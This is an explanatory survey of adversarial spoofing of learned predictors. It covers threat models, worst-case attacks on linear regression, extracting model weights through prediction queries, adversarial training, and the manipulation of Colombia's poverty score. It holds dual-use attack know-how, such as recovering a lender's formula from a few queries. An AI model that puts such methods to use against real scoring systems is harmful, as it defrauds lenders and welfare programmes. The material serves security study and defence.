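# Adversarial spoofing of learned regression models: how crafted inputs fool them, and what defences have achieved

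## What it means to spoof a learned predictor

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. In the most familiar kind of attack, the attacker changes only the model's input. For example, a spammer rewords an email until the filter passes it, or someone puts a few stickers on a road sign so that a camera system misreads it. Researchers call these evasion attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces them to theoretical work of 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to compute inputs that fool neural networks.

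The target is a learned predictor, a function fitted to data that turns many input numbers, called features, into an output such as a score, a forecast or a label. The fitting is called regression when the output lies on a continuous scale and classification when it is one of a few labels. The two are closely related, since most classifiers compute a score and then apply a cut-off. Many of these predictors are data-mined, meaning that their builders kept any correlation that helped the prediction, without requiring a theory of why it held.

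### A loan score, fitted and tested

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record holds the borrower's yearly income in thousands, years in the current job and number of open credit cards, together with the percentage of the loan that the borrower repaid. The simplest regression model is a weighted sum of the three features plus a constant. To fit it, the lender's software tries values for the constant and the weights, predicts every old loan, squares each error and adds the squares up. It keeps the values that make the total smallest. Say the result is

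score = 40 + 0.3 × income + 2 × years + 3 × cards.

The fitted model adds three points for each credit card because people with more cards happened to repay more in the old records, not because anyone decided that cards are a sign of reliability.

A model can fit its training data well by reproducing random quirks in it, so the lender trains the model on 8,000 of the loans and measures its errors on the other 2,000. If future applicants come from the same population as past ones, the average error on those 2,000 loans is a fair estimate of the average error on future loans. Statisticians call this assumption "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed.

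An applicant with an income of 50,000, two years in the job and one card scores 40 + 15 + 4 + 3 = 62, below the 70 the lender requires for approval. The applicant then opens three more cards, scores 71 and gets the loan, with the same ability to repay as the week before. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) also uses opening more cards as its example of manipulation that takes little effort.

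The test on held-back loans did not reveal this problem, partly because nobody in the old records was opening cards to please this lender. The estimate of three points per card came from borrowers without that motive. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a clearer example. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with success at school, so a school could use it to select students. The rule would stop working once parents heard of it and filled their attics with unread books. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

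The test also reports only an average, while an attacker looks for exceptions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search may find one quickly. Such failures cluster where training data are sparse. Biggio and Roli point out in their 2018 survey, *Wild Patterns*, that a model can give almost any answer in a region with hardly any training examples without raising its training error. In one such region of the loan formula, an applicant with no income, no job and fourteen cards scores 82.

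### Spoofing and its neighbours

Spoofing means shaping an input so that a predictor gives the output the attacker wants, without the true value changing to match. The input can be true, like the applicant's new cards, or false, like an inflated self-reported income. It also doesn't have to look odd. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition in which an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like.

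Spoofing differs from ordinary error, which nobody chooses. The score will overrate a borrower who falls ill next year and underrate some others. Spoofing also differs from a change in the population. In a recession, for example, years in the job may stop predicting repayment, and the score then errs systematically even though no applicant has done anything to cause it. Retraining on fresh data will largely fix that problem, but it may not fix spoofing, because applicants can respond to the new formula as they did to the old one.

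Poisoning is an attack on the training data. To poison the lender's model, someone could slip invented records of reliable borrowers who hold many cards into the lender's files. They would need access to those files before the model was fitted, whereas a spoofer only needs to fill in an application form.

The hardest distinction is between spoofing and real improvement. A borrower who gets a higher score by becoming more creditworthy has not spoofed the model. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) makes the distinction exact by treating a person's response to a scoring rule as an intervention in a causal system. Gaming changes only the prediction, while improvement also changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more has improved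 if contributing makes people better engineers, but is gaming the rule if good engineers merely tend to contribute. The company's records can show the same correlation in both cases. Data-mined models don't work out which variables cause which, but Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for designing rules that reward improvement would have to.

The same feature can invite both gaming and genuine improvement. Credit scores commonly use utilization, the share of a borrower's credit limit in use. A borrower can lower it by paying off debt or by persuading the bank to raise the limit. Earlier research counted every such response as manipulation, whereas *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows a single rule to induce both strategic changes and genuine improvement. Miller and colleagues concede that "gaming" usually means bad from the operator's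 point of view, and that people may have a legitimate interest in some control over a rule used to judge them. "Attacker" is used here as a technical term that includes the applicant with four cards.

### Threat models

A claim that a predictor resists spoofing is meaningful only if it comes with a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. Security researchers call that statement a threat model, and it has four parts.

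The first is the **goal**. The loan applicant's attack is targeted because it aims for a particular result, a score above 70. A saboteur who would accept any wrong answer is running an untargeted attack, which is usually easier. In malware detection, the defender may care about only one kind of error, classifying a malicious program as harmless. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, warns that success rates measured against different goals or different attackers cannot be compared directly.

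Attacks also differ in the attacker's **knowledge** of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model and can see the three points a card directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs. Researchers call the many cases in between gray-box. Keeping the formula secret gives only limited protection. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), applicants who face an unpublished rule estimate it from what they can observe of other people's features and results. An attacker can also fit a substitute model to similar data and develop an attack on it, which often works on the real model too. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to keep secret at most something small and replaceable, like a key. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography.

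The third part is the set of **permitted changes**. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on models fitted to data from the lending platform Lending Club, and altered only features that an applicant can change. For images, sound and files, Gilmer and colleagues describe a range from attacks whose altered input must be indistinguishable from the original to attacks that may use any input at all. Real attackers often fall between these extremes. For example, a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate a worse picture to see the fight.

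The last factor is the **number of tries** an attacker gets. A program that queries an online service can experiment far more than someone who applies for one loan a year. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a cap of ten tries per person may be an obstacle, but a cap of 10,000 probably is not.

An attacker who is assumed to know the model should also be assumed to know its defences. An attack designed with the defence in mind is called an adaptive attack, and Biggio and Roli recount a case that shows why such attacks matter. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it. Against a nonlinear version, their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the nonlinearity made the detector robust. In Biggio and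 Roli's view, the attack suited linear models and was too simple for this one. Biggio and others then devised an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in feature space along which a model's output changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. Some later defences hid the gradient from the attacker's algorithm without removing the weakness, a failure known as gradient masking.

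Carlini and colleagues therefore regard tests against non-adaptive attacks as of very limited use. The lending study partly supports this view. Models that Niewzwaag and colleagues had trained to withstand one gradient-based attack coped well with closely related attacks, but the training protected them only weakly against salt-and-pepper noise, a form of random corruption. They conclude that testing a defence against a single attack overstates its strength. That seems right, although random noise is a poor substitute for an applicant who is deliberately trying to fool the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that a system's ability to survive random corruption is no evidence that it can survive an adaptive adversary.

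### Measuring a change

Experiments must express the permitted changes in numbers, usually as a perturbation budget, which limits the size of the change under a stated norm. Suppose the lender rescales the three features so that one unit equals each feature's typical spread among past applicants, and an attacker shifts them by 2, 1 and 2 units.

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(2² + 1² + 2²) = √9 = 3.
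- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single shift, here 2.

The two norms permit different attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 2 lets the attacker move all three features by 2 at once, a straight-line distance of about 3.5, which exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 3. That ℓ2 budget would let the attacker move one feature by 3 and leave the others unchanged, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. The two norms of the same change can differ much more when there are many features. If an attacker changes each of the 150,000 values in a photograph by 0.01, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9.

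For a fixed budget, a tester can report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still answers correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack may lower the robust accuracy. For most models nobody can compute the true worst case, though a short formula gives it for linear regression, and for some classifiers a certificate can prove that no change within the budget alters a given answer. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget. A model that is more accurate than another on clean inputs may collapse at a smaller budget.

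Researchers disagree about how relevant a norm is to real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues object that most papers on defences against small perturbations assume a limit that real attackers don't face, as the example of the pirate with the boxing match shows. Carlini and colleagues grant that the setting is highly limited but defend it as a well-defined minimum, since a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against freer ones. Both can be right, because failure under a norm budget is much more informative than success. A norm is also an awkward measure for loan scores, since raising a feature by three can take an afternoon if it counts credit cards, or three years if it counts years in a job. Research on scores therefore tends to replace the budget with a manipulation cost, which measures how hard it is for a person to change each feature.

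### Who moves first

Hardt and colleagues describe the contest as a game with two moves. The defender publishes a classifier, and the person being classified then changes the input in whatever way benefits them most. The defender therefore needs a rule that still works after everyone has adapted to it.

The defender has an advantage if the attacker must choose a method first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a method fixed in advance produces inputs of a recognisable kind, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker's method starts from the defender's current model, because each new model then leads to a new kind of input.

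In practice both sides usually move many times, and Zrnic and colleagues argue that their relative speed determines who in effect moves first. If a provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers revise their emails once a week, a spammer gains little by beating the current filter, because later versions will screen most of that week's mail. The slower side has to plan for the faster side's response, which makes it the first mover. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one standard setting, logistic regression where subjects can change their features but not their true labels, both sides are better off when the subjects move first and the model is fitted in response.

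A defender can use this advantage only if it learns the truth soon enough. A mail provider gets complaints within hours, but a lender may have to wait years to see whether the four-card applicant repays, and may have approved thousands of similar applications by then.

### The arms race and security by design

Biggio and Roli say that attackers and designers are usually in a reactive arms race, in which the attacker studies the system and devises an attack, then the designer studies the attack and devises a countermeasure. In their example, spam filters learned to recognise typical spam words, so spammers misspelled those words and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began to put the text inside an attached image. Defenders responded with signatures of known images and software that reads text in pictures, so spammers covered the images with random noise, much like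 the distorted puzzles websites use to block spam programs. Defenders then trained classifiers on visual features. Image spam declined, and spammers moved on to other tricks.

Biggio and Roli accept that in some applications, reacting to attacks works better than trying to foresee them all, provided that the defender detects new attacks promptly, retrains often and has experts check the model's decisions. But reacting cannot stop an attack that nobody has seen before, so someone suffers a loss before the defender responds.

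Designers can instead test for attacks privately before releasing the system. They model the likely attacker, simulate the attack, measure the damage, add a countermeasure where the damage warrants one, and repeat. Biggio and Roli use the term "security by design" for defences built to hold against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the system. They contrast this with security by obscurity, where the defender denies access to the model or randomises its answers so that probing reveals less. Hardt and colleagues also doubt that secrecy is reliable in credit scoring, because information leaks, outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions, and regulation sometimes requires disclosure.

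Security by design depends on how well the designer anticipates attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found that 100 of them were adversarial, made without optimisation by simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. Protection can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a model that rejects whatever looks unlike its training data will reject some legitimate but unusual cases.

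Biggio and Roli note that if an attacker's features become identical to those of a legitimate case, no learning algorithm can tell the two apart. The applicant who opened three cards last week and the applicant who has held four for years look the same in the lender's data. To distinguish them, the lender has to record another feature, such as the age of each card, and preferably one that is hard to fake.

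## Linear regression: the attack worked out exactly

For linear regression, a short derivation gives the largest error an attacker can cause within a perturbation budget, and the change to the input that causes it. The derivation also provides a way to test a popular explanation of why models are fragile, and shows limits on what a defence can achieve.

### The worst-case error

Let x be the list of features and β the list of weights, so the model predicts the weighted sum xᵀβ. This omits any constant, such as the lender's 40, because the attacker can't change it. If the true value is y, the clean error is y − xᵀβ. An attacker who adds Δx to the input shifts the prediction by exactly Δxᵀβ.

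Hölder's inequality limits that shift. It states that |Δxᵀβ| ≤ ‖Δx‖_p ‖β‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ2 norm pairs with itself, and the ℓ∞ norm pairs with the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values. Under a budget of ‖Δx‖_p ≤ δ, the attacker can therefore move the prediction by up to δ‖β‖_q in either direction. An attacker who wants the largest possible error chooses the direction that adds to the existing one, and the squared error becomes

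(|y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖_q)².

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove this formula and give the changes that reach the limit:

- Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every feature by δ, up or down according to the sign of its weight.
- Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight.
- Under an ℓ1 budget, which caps the sum of all the moves, the attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest weight.

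Suppose the typical spread among the lender's past applicants is 20,000 in income, three years in the job and one card. In those units, the weights in the lender's formula are 6, 6 and 3. Their ℓ2 norm is √(36 + 36 + 9) = 9, so an ℓ2 budget of 1 can raise the applicant with 62 points to 71, just over the threshold. The best attack adds about 13,300 in income, two years in the job and a third of a card. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 can add 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 points, and an ℓ1 budget of 1 can add only 6. The result includes a third of a card because the calculation treats every feature as continuous. It also ignores how hard each feature is to change.

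The term δ‖β‖_q does not depend on x or y, so the same change to the features moves every applicant's score by the same amount. An attacker who has worked out this change once can reuse it or sell it. The term is also a certificate, because no change within the budget can move any prediction further. A spoofer may want a higher score rather than the largest error. If the score underrates an applicant by five points and the applicant raises it by nine, it ends up four points too high, which is slightly more accurate than before the attack.

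Ribeiro and Schön also show that the average squared error under attack always lies between S and 2S, where S is the clean squared error plus δ²‖β‖_q². To a fair approximation, then, a linear model's fragility depends on its clean error and the size of its weights.

### Ten thousand weak features

Ribeiro and Schön adapt an example from research on classifiers. The outcome y has variance 1, and each of m features equals y/√m plus independent noise of variance 1/m. A single feature predicts y poorly, because its signal and noise have equal variance. The model gives every feature the weight 1/√m. In the weighted sum, the signals add up to y and the noise terms largely cancel, leaving an error of variance 1/m. With 10,000 features, the typical error is 0.01.

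Each feature has a variance of 2/m, half from signal and half from noise, so with 10,000 features its standard deviation is about 0.014. Suppose an attacker moves every feature by a tenth of that, about 0.0014, in the worst direction. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so the prediction shifts by about 0.14. If the moves have random signs, their effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.0014.

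| | m = 100 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clean error | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A tenth of a feature's standard deviation | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| Shift if every feature moves that far in the worst direction | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Typical shift if the signs are random | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| Typical error under the worst-direction attack | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Shift if every feature moves by 0.01 in the worst direction | 0.1 | 1 |

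The worst-direction shift is the same in both columns, because the weights' ℓ1 norm grows as √m while a tenth of a standard deviation shrinks as 1/√m. The clean error and the random shift, however, are both smaller for the large model. The worst-direction shift is therefore 1.4 times the clean error and ten times the random shift for the small model, but 14 times and a hundred times for the large one. A tester who added random noise to the large model's inputs would see a change well below its clean error and might well call the model robust.

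*Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) uses an exact average for normally distributed data, which gives the typical error under attack. This error is 0.15 for the larger model and 0.23 for the smaller one. The larger model looks more fragile only because it is more accurate before the attack. Both models remain far better than always predicting the average, which gives a typical error of 1.

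### Does high dimension make models fragile?

In linear regression, a model with more features can be either more or less robust to adversarial inputs, depending on several assumptions. These assumptions usually go unstated in a common explanation of adversarial inputs, which is that a model with many features is fragile because many tiny changes add up to a large one. Ribeiro and Schön contrast this explanation with competing research in which larger models are more robust.

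One assumption is that the permitted move per feature stays the same as the number of features, m, grows. In the last row of the table it does, and the shift rises from 0.1 to 1. But the features get smaller as m grows, so a move of 0.01 is 7% of a standard deviation with 100 features and 71% with 10,000. Multiplying every feature by √m turns the example into m noisy readings of y, each with noise of variance 1. The model now gives each reading the weight 1/m and makes the same predictions, but its weights have an ℓ1 norm of 1 for any m, so a fixed move per feature no longer causes a larger shift as m grows. Ribeiro and Schön describe setups like the original one as mismatched, because they keep the input's ℓ2 length constant and then apply an ℓ∞ attack of fixed size. They add that the mismatch is often hidden in influential arguments about fragility.

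The explanation also assumes that the attacker can change every feature. Extra features that the attacker can't change protect the model. If the attacker can change only ten features, each by a tenth of its standard deviation, the shift is 0.014 in the model with 100 features and 0.00014 in the model with 10,000.

Finally, real weights come from fitting a limited number of examples. When a model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and Ribeiro and Schön study the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Take independent features of variance 1, with signal and noise each contributing a variance of 1 to the outcome. Their large-sample formula then gives these ℓ2 norms for the fitted weights:

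| Features per training example | ℓ2 norm of the weights |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.46 |

Against an ℓ2 attack, extra features hurt until there are about as many features as examples, and after that they help. But with ten features per example, the model in this setup resists the attack because it hardly responds to its input. Its clean squared error is 2.01, while always predicting the average would give 2.

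A simulation by Ribeiro and Schön is more encouraging. They generated features as noisy views of 20 hidden variables and fitted models to 200 examples. Adding features kept improving the clean predictions, and once features outnumbered examples, it also reduced the error under ℓ2 attack. The error under ℓ∞ attack depended on how the features were scaled as their number grew. It rose in proportion to the number of features if they were shrunk to keep the input's ℓ2 length constant, but stayed roughly level if they were shrunk only enough to keep the largest feature at a constant size.

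The two norms give different answers because spreading weight over more features lowers the weights' ℓ2 norm but not necessarily their ℓ1 norm. For m features, the ℓ1 norm can be up to √m times the ℓ2 norm. In the simulations the fitted weights came close to that limit, though the general argument for this rests partly on a conjecture. Whether a linear model is fragile therefore depends not only on the number of features but also on how the attack budget scales, which features the attacker can change and how the fitting distributed the weights.

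### Recovering the weights by asking

An attacker needs to know β, at least approximately, and this is easy to learn if the model returns exact scores to anyone who asks. Four test applications are enough for the lender's formula. A form with zeros everywhere scores 40, which is the constant. A form with an income of one thousand and zeros elsewhere scores 40.3, one with a single year in the job scores 42, and one with a single card scores 43. Subtracting 40 from each of the last three scores gives the weights. In general, a linear model with m features and a constant has m + 1 unknowns, and each exact score gives one linear equation, so recovering all the unknowns takes m + 1 queries whose equations are independent.

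*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. The attacker converts each probability back into the score and solves the equations. The researchers trained a model in their own Amazon account, then copied it with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per 1,000 queries, an attack of that size would cost less than a dollar. When a service returned only labels, attacks on some model types needed up to 100 times as many queries, but still produced copies that matched on more than 99% of inputs.

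Explanations can reveal more than predictions. Some services report how sensitive a prediction is to each feature. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, points out that for a linear model these sensitivities are the weights, so one such explanation is enough to recover them. Other services tell a refused applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. If "smallest" means the shortest ℓ2 distance, that change points exactly along β. The survey lists work that recovers linear classifiers exactly from a few queries of this kind, provided that the explanations are exact. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that for many other kinds of model, the number of queries needed for a complete extraction is still unknown.

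Hiding the scores and returning only decisions doesn't always help either. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) studies systems that predict a cost for each option and return only the cheapest permitted combination. If the system accepts or rejects each option separately, its answers reveal only whether each predicted cost is positive or negative, and no number of queries will determine the weights. But if the options compete for a limited budget, an attacker who can submit any input can in principle recover the whole model up to a scale factor. The proposed attack fits a model to the answers collected so far, then queries inputs near the points where that model's decision would change.

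### Less precise answers

Elmachtoub and colleagues defend the system by randomising its decision only when the predicted costs lie close to such a switching point. There the alternatives cost nearly the same, so a wrong choice does little harm, and the average loss grows at most in proportion to the width of the randomised zone. In tests on synthetic problems and on short-video recommendation, the defence could increase the attackers' errors while making decisions only modestly worse. The proof that it increases these errors covers only attackers who treat each answer as the true optimum. It does not cover the most important case, an adaptive attacker who knows about the randomised zone and could discount answers from it.

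A cruder option is to make every answer slightly wrong. Filmus, Moran and Nesterova (2026), in *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries*, study how accurately anyone can recover d hidden coefficients when the responder can mislead them by shifting each answer by up to τ. Even with unlimited queries, the worst-case ℓ2 error of the recovered coefficients is at least √(2d/(d + 1)) × τ, or about 1.4τ when d is large. Getting close to that minimum takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with d. This is a substantial obstacle to exact extraction of a model with thousands of coefficients.

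The result assumes that all queries have the same length, which a real service has to enforce. Suppose the lender rounds scores to the nearest five points. An attacker who submits one form with no cards and another with 100 gets scores of 40 and 340. Each is within 2.5 points of the unrounded score, so the weight per card is within 0.05 of 3. The lender therefore has to reject implausible inputs as well as round the scores.

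Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, examine how imprecise answers affect the number of queries an attacker needs in a related problem. A system compresses each long input into k numbers with a hidden linear formula, and estimates the input's ℓ2 length from those numbers alone. The attacker sees only the estimates and tries to make them wrong. If the estimates are meant to be accurate to within a fraction α, about k + α²k² queries are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This holds even if the system is designed with knowledge of the attack and can change how it answers after every query. With k = 10,000, the formula gives 20,000 queries for estimates accurate to within 1%, and about a million for estimates accurate to within 10%.

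Cohen and Stemmer show that noisy answers can force the attacker to make about that many queries in some settings. Noise therefore does offer protection, but only a limited amount, because making the answers ten times less accurate increases the number of queries the attacker needs by at most a factor of about a hundred. The theorem applies to length estimates, not regression weights, but the attack resembles black-box attacks on learned models, in which the attacker tries random changes and uses the answers to work out which directions matter.

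A spoofer also needs less information than someone who wants to copy the model. The worst-case ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the weights. An ℓ2 attack based on an estimate of β that is off by 30 degrees still achieves 87% of the maximum shift. Rounding and noise will therefore tend to protect the model better against copying than against spoofing.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training fits a model to inputs crafted to fool it. For neural networks, the trainer has to search for those inputs again and again. In linear regression the worst-case formula replaces the search, and the trainer minimises the average over the training data of

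(|yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| + δ‖β‖_q)².

This function of β is convex, so it has no false minima where the fitting software could get stuck. Ribeiro and Schön minimised it with a general-purpose package.

The expression closely resembles those of two much older methods: ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, and the lasso, which adds one proportional to their ℓ1 norm. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared adversarial training with both methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables to predict disease progression. As they varied the strength of each method, training against ℓ∞ attacks gave nearly the same weights as the lasso, and training against ℓ2 attacks closely followed ridge regression. Unlike the lasso's penalty, the ℓ∞ budget can be set well without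 knowing how noisy the outcomes are.

Adversarial training helps little at either extreme of the attack budget. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, with more features than examples and a budget below a certain threshold, the ordinary perfect fit with the smallest norm is already a solution to the adversarial training problem. With a large enough budget, adversarial training sets every weight to zero, so the model ignores its input. In the weak-features example with plenty of data, this happens once the attacker can move each feature by about 89% of its standard deviation.

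In the same example, with 10,000 features and the smaller budget of a tenth of a standard deviation, training against the attack barely helps. The best defended weights are only about 0.2% smaller than the original ones and reduce the average squared error under attack by about 0.2%. All the features are equally useful and equally exposed, so there are no bad ones for training to drop. Training can help more when the model puts weight on features that add little accuracy or has fitted noise.

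It also has to assume the right norm. In Ribeiro and Schön's simulations with the mismatched scaling, the ℓ1 norm of the ridge weights and the exposure to ℓ∞ attacks both kept growing as they added features, no matter how strong the penalty was. The lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training prevented that growth.

Dohmatob and Scetbon study how much accuracy a model must lose to become robust. They prove that, for any norm, shrinking the true weights by a particular amount comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error under attack. A modeller who can accept the resulting loss of clean accuracy need not give up any more, while one who needs greater accuracy may have to accept less robustness. The gain in robustness can still be small. For example, with independent features of variance 1, no noise in the outcome, an outcome variance of 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 1, this method halves every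 weight. The clean squared error rises from 0 to 0.25, while the squared error under attack falls only from 1 to 0.90, the lowest any linear model can achieve.

### Training against a predicted attacker

Worst-case training defends against an attacker who wants the largest error. A house seller instead wants a higher valuation, and a defender who knows this can model the seller directly. This is again the two-move game, written as a bilevel problem, with the attacker's optimisation nested inside the defender's.

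*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of two identical houses, one 1 km from a station and the other 4 km away. The owner of the second could report a shorter distance to raise its valuation, but claiming to be next to the station would be too easy to catch. In the model, each attacker has a target above the true value and changes the features to bring the prediction as close to that target as possible, while keeping the altered record similar to the original. Many different false records can produce the same valuation. Benfield and colleagues assume that the attacker picks the one that hurts the defender most, which makes their method "pessimistic". The defender then minimises the error on ordinary records plus the error on a few that the simulated attacker controls.

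They tested the method on quality scores for 4,898 wines and sale prices for 414 houses, altering some of the test records to push the predictions up by two standard deviations. The best models had a lower squared error than ordinary linear regression and an earlier pessimistic method. On both data sets, the best setting required a similarity of 0.95 between altered and original records. The simulated attacker controlled one record for the wines and two for the houses. When the simulated attacker controlled many more records, the error rose to about that of ordinary regression, because the defender was preparing for a stronger attacker than the one in the test.

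The test was also easier than a real contest because Benfield and colleagues computed the attacks against a model's initial weights rather than the defended model, so the attacker never responded to the defence. The results show that the method copes with attacks designed for another model, but not how it would fare against an adaptive attack.

The similarity rule also has a gap, because cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. A seller who multiplies every figure in the record by 1.2 keeps a perfect similarity of 1, but the valuation rises by 20% because the paper's prediction formula has no constant term. A separate limit on each feature would close this gap.

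Benfield and colleagues also use the simulated attacks to look for vulnerable features. They consider a feature easy to exploit if the attacker moved it only slightly, as with a wine's chloride content, and resilient if the attacker moved it a long way, as with a house's distance from the station. The worst-case formula suggests the opposite for ℓ2 attacks, where the attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight. A feature may hardly move because changing it has little effect on the prediction, so the defender should probably worry more about the distance to the station.

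In many markets the attacker faces several models at once, as when an applicant sends the same form to five lenders, each with its own formula. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) treats this as a game between one attacker and several defenders who all fit linear models. An approximate version of the game has exactly one equilibrium in which all the defenders use the same weights, and the paper gives an algorithm for finding it. In experiments, models with those weights were significantly more robust than conventional regularised regression.

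## Welfare and credit scores that people can game

Research on welfare and credit scores accounts for how hard it is to manipulate a score, which the worst-case formula for linear regression leaves out. Colombia's poverty score shows what can happen when manipulation suddenly becomes easier.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s the Colombian government made it a priority to direct social spending to the poor. It set up a household register, known by its Spanish acronym SISBEN, that scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 for other programmes too, such as educational subsidies and food for the elderly. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003.

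An interviewer visited each home with a questionnaire, and a computer program turned the answers into points and added them up. The designers wanted to measure long-term living conditions, so much of the score came from schooling, building materials and plumbing. The following table applies the official weights to an invented family of four, with two children and two earners, living in a two-room home.

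| Component | Answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education and job | Main earner finished primary school and works in a small firm without social security; five years of schooling on average | 7.60 |
| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, up to three basic appliances | 17.35 |
| Household | Half the members are children, half are employed, half a room per person, income per head 30% of the minimum wage | 5.65 |
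| Utilities | Piped water, toilet connected to the sewer, rubbish collection | 17.36 |
| Total | | 47.96 |

This family just misses the cut-off. If it reported taking its rubbish to a container instead of having it collected, its score would be 46.82 and it would qualify. Reporting a latrine instead of its toilet would bring the score down to 43.58.

The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers. A family could therefore lie to the interviewer, and the interviewer, a data clerk or a local politician could change the record afterwards.

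### The jump at 47

At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify. Interviews increased around mayoral elections, most clearly before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover regard this as strategic, but not necessarily corrupt, behaviour by local politicians.

Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency gave municipal administrators the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more families scored just under 47 than just above it. Camacho and Conover's yearly estimates of this drop in the distribution at 47 were at most 0.08 from 1994 to 1997, 0.87 in 1998, 1.68 in 2001 and 1.55 in 2003.

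When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so the cheats had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the scores from them. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. These people came from different neighbourhoods, but all were recorded as having the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and all scored 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half the respondents in a national household survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

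Explanations other than manipulation fit poorly. A recession in 1999 would not have produced a sharp break at exactly 47, though it could have lowered scores. Independent household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 show no such break. The formula itself doesn't create one either. Camacho and Conover counted how many of its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score, and found a smooth curve.

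Camacho and Conover also tested whether politics played a part. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later. In the six months before an election, the jump at the cut-off was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitiveness went with an increase of about 0.18 standard deviations in the jump. This estimate uses only 132 observations, and is significant at the 5% level for a narrow band around the cut-off but mostly at the 10% level for a wider one. They found no such link earlier in the election year or in the year before, which supports the political explanation. They kept the finding in the version published in 2011.

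By a rough calculation in the working paper, about three million of the country's roughly 40 million people had their scores changed. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the survey data. Camacho and Conover note that the fraud took resources from poorer families if these people got help because of their political connections, but corrected a fault in the formula if they were truly in need.

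### Secret formulas and cross-checks

The timing of the jump suggests that releasing the formula made cheating much easier. But families were also learning at the time that an interview wasn't enough and they needed a low score, which gave politicians more reason to provide one.

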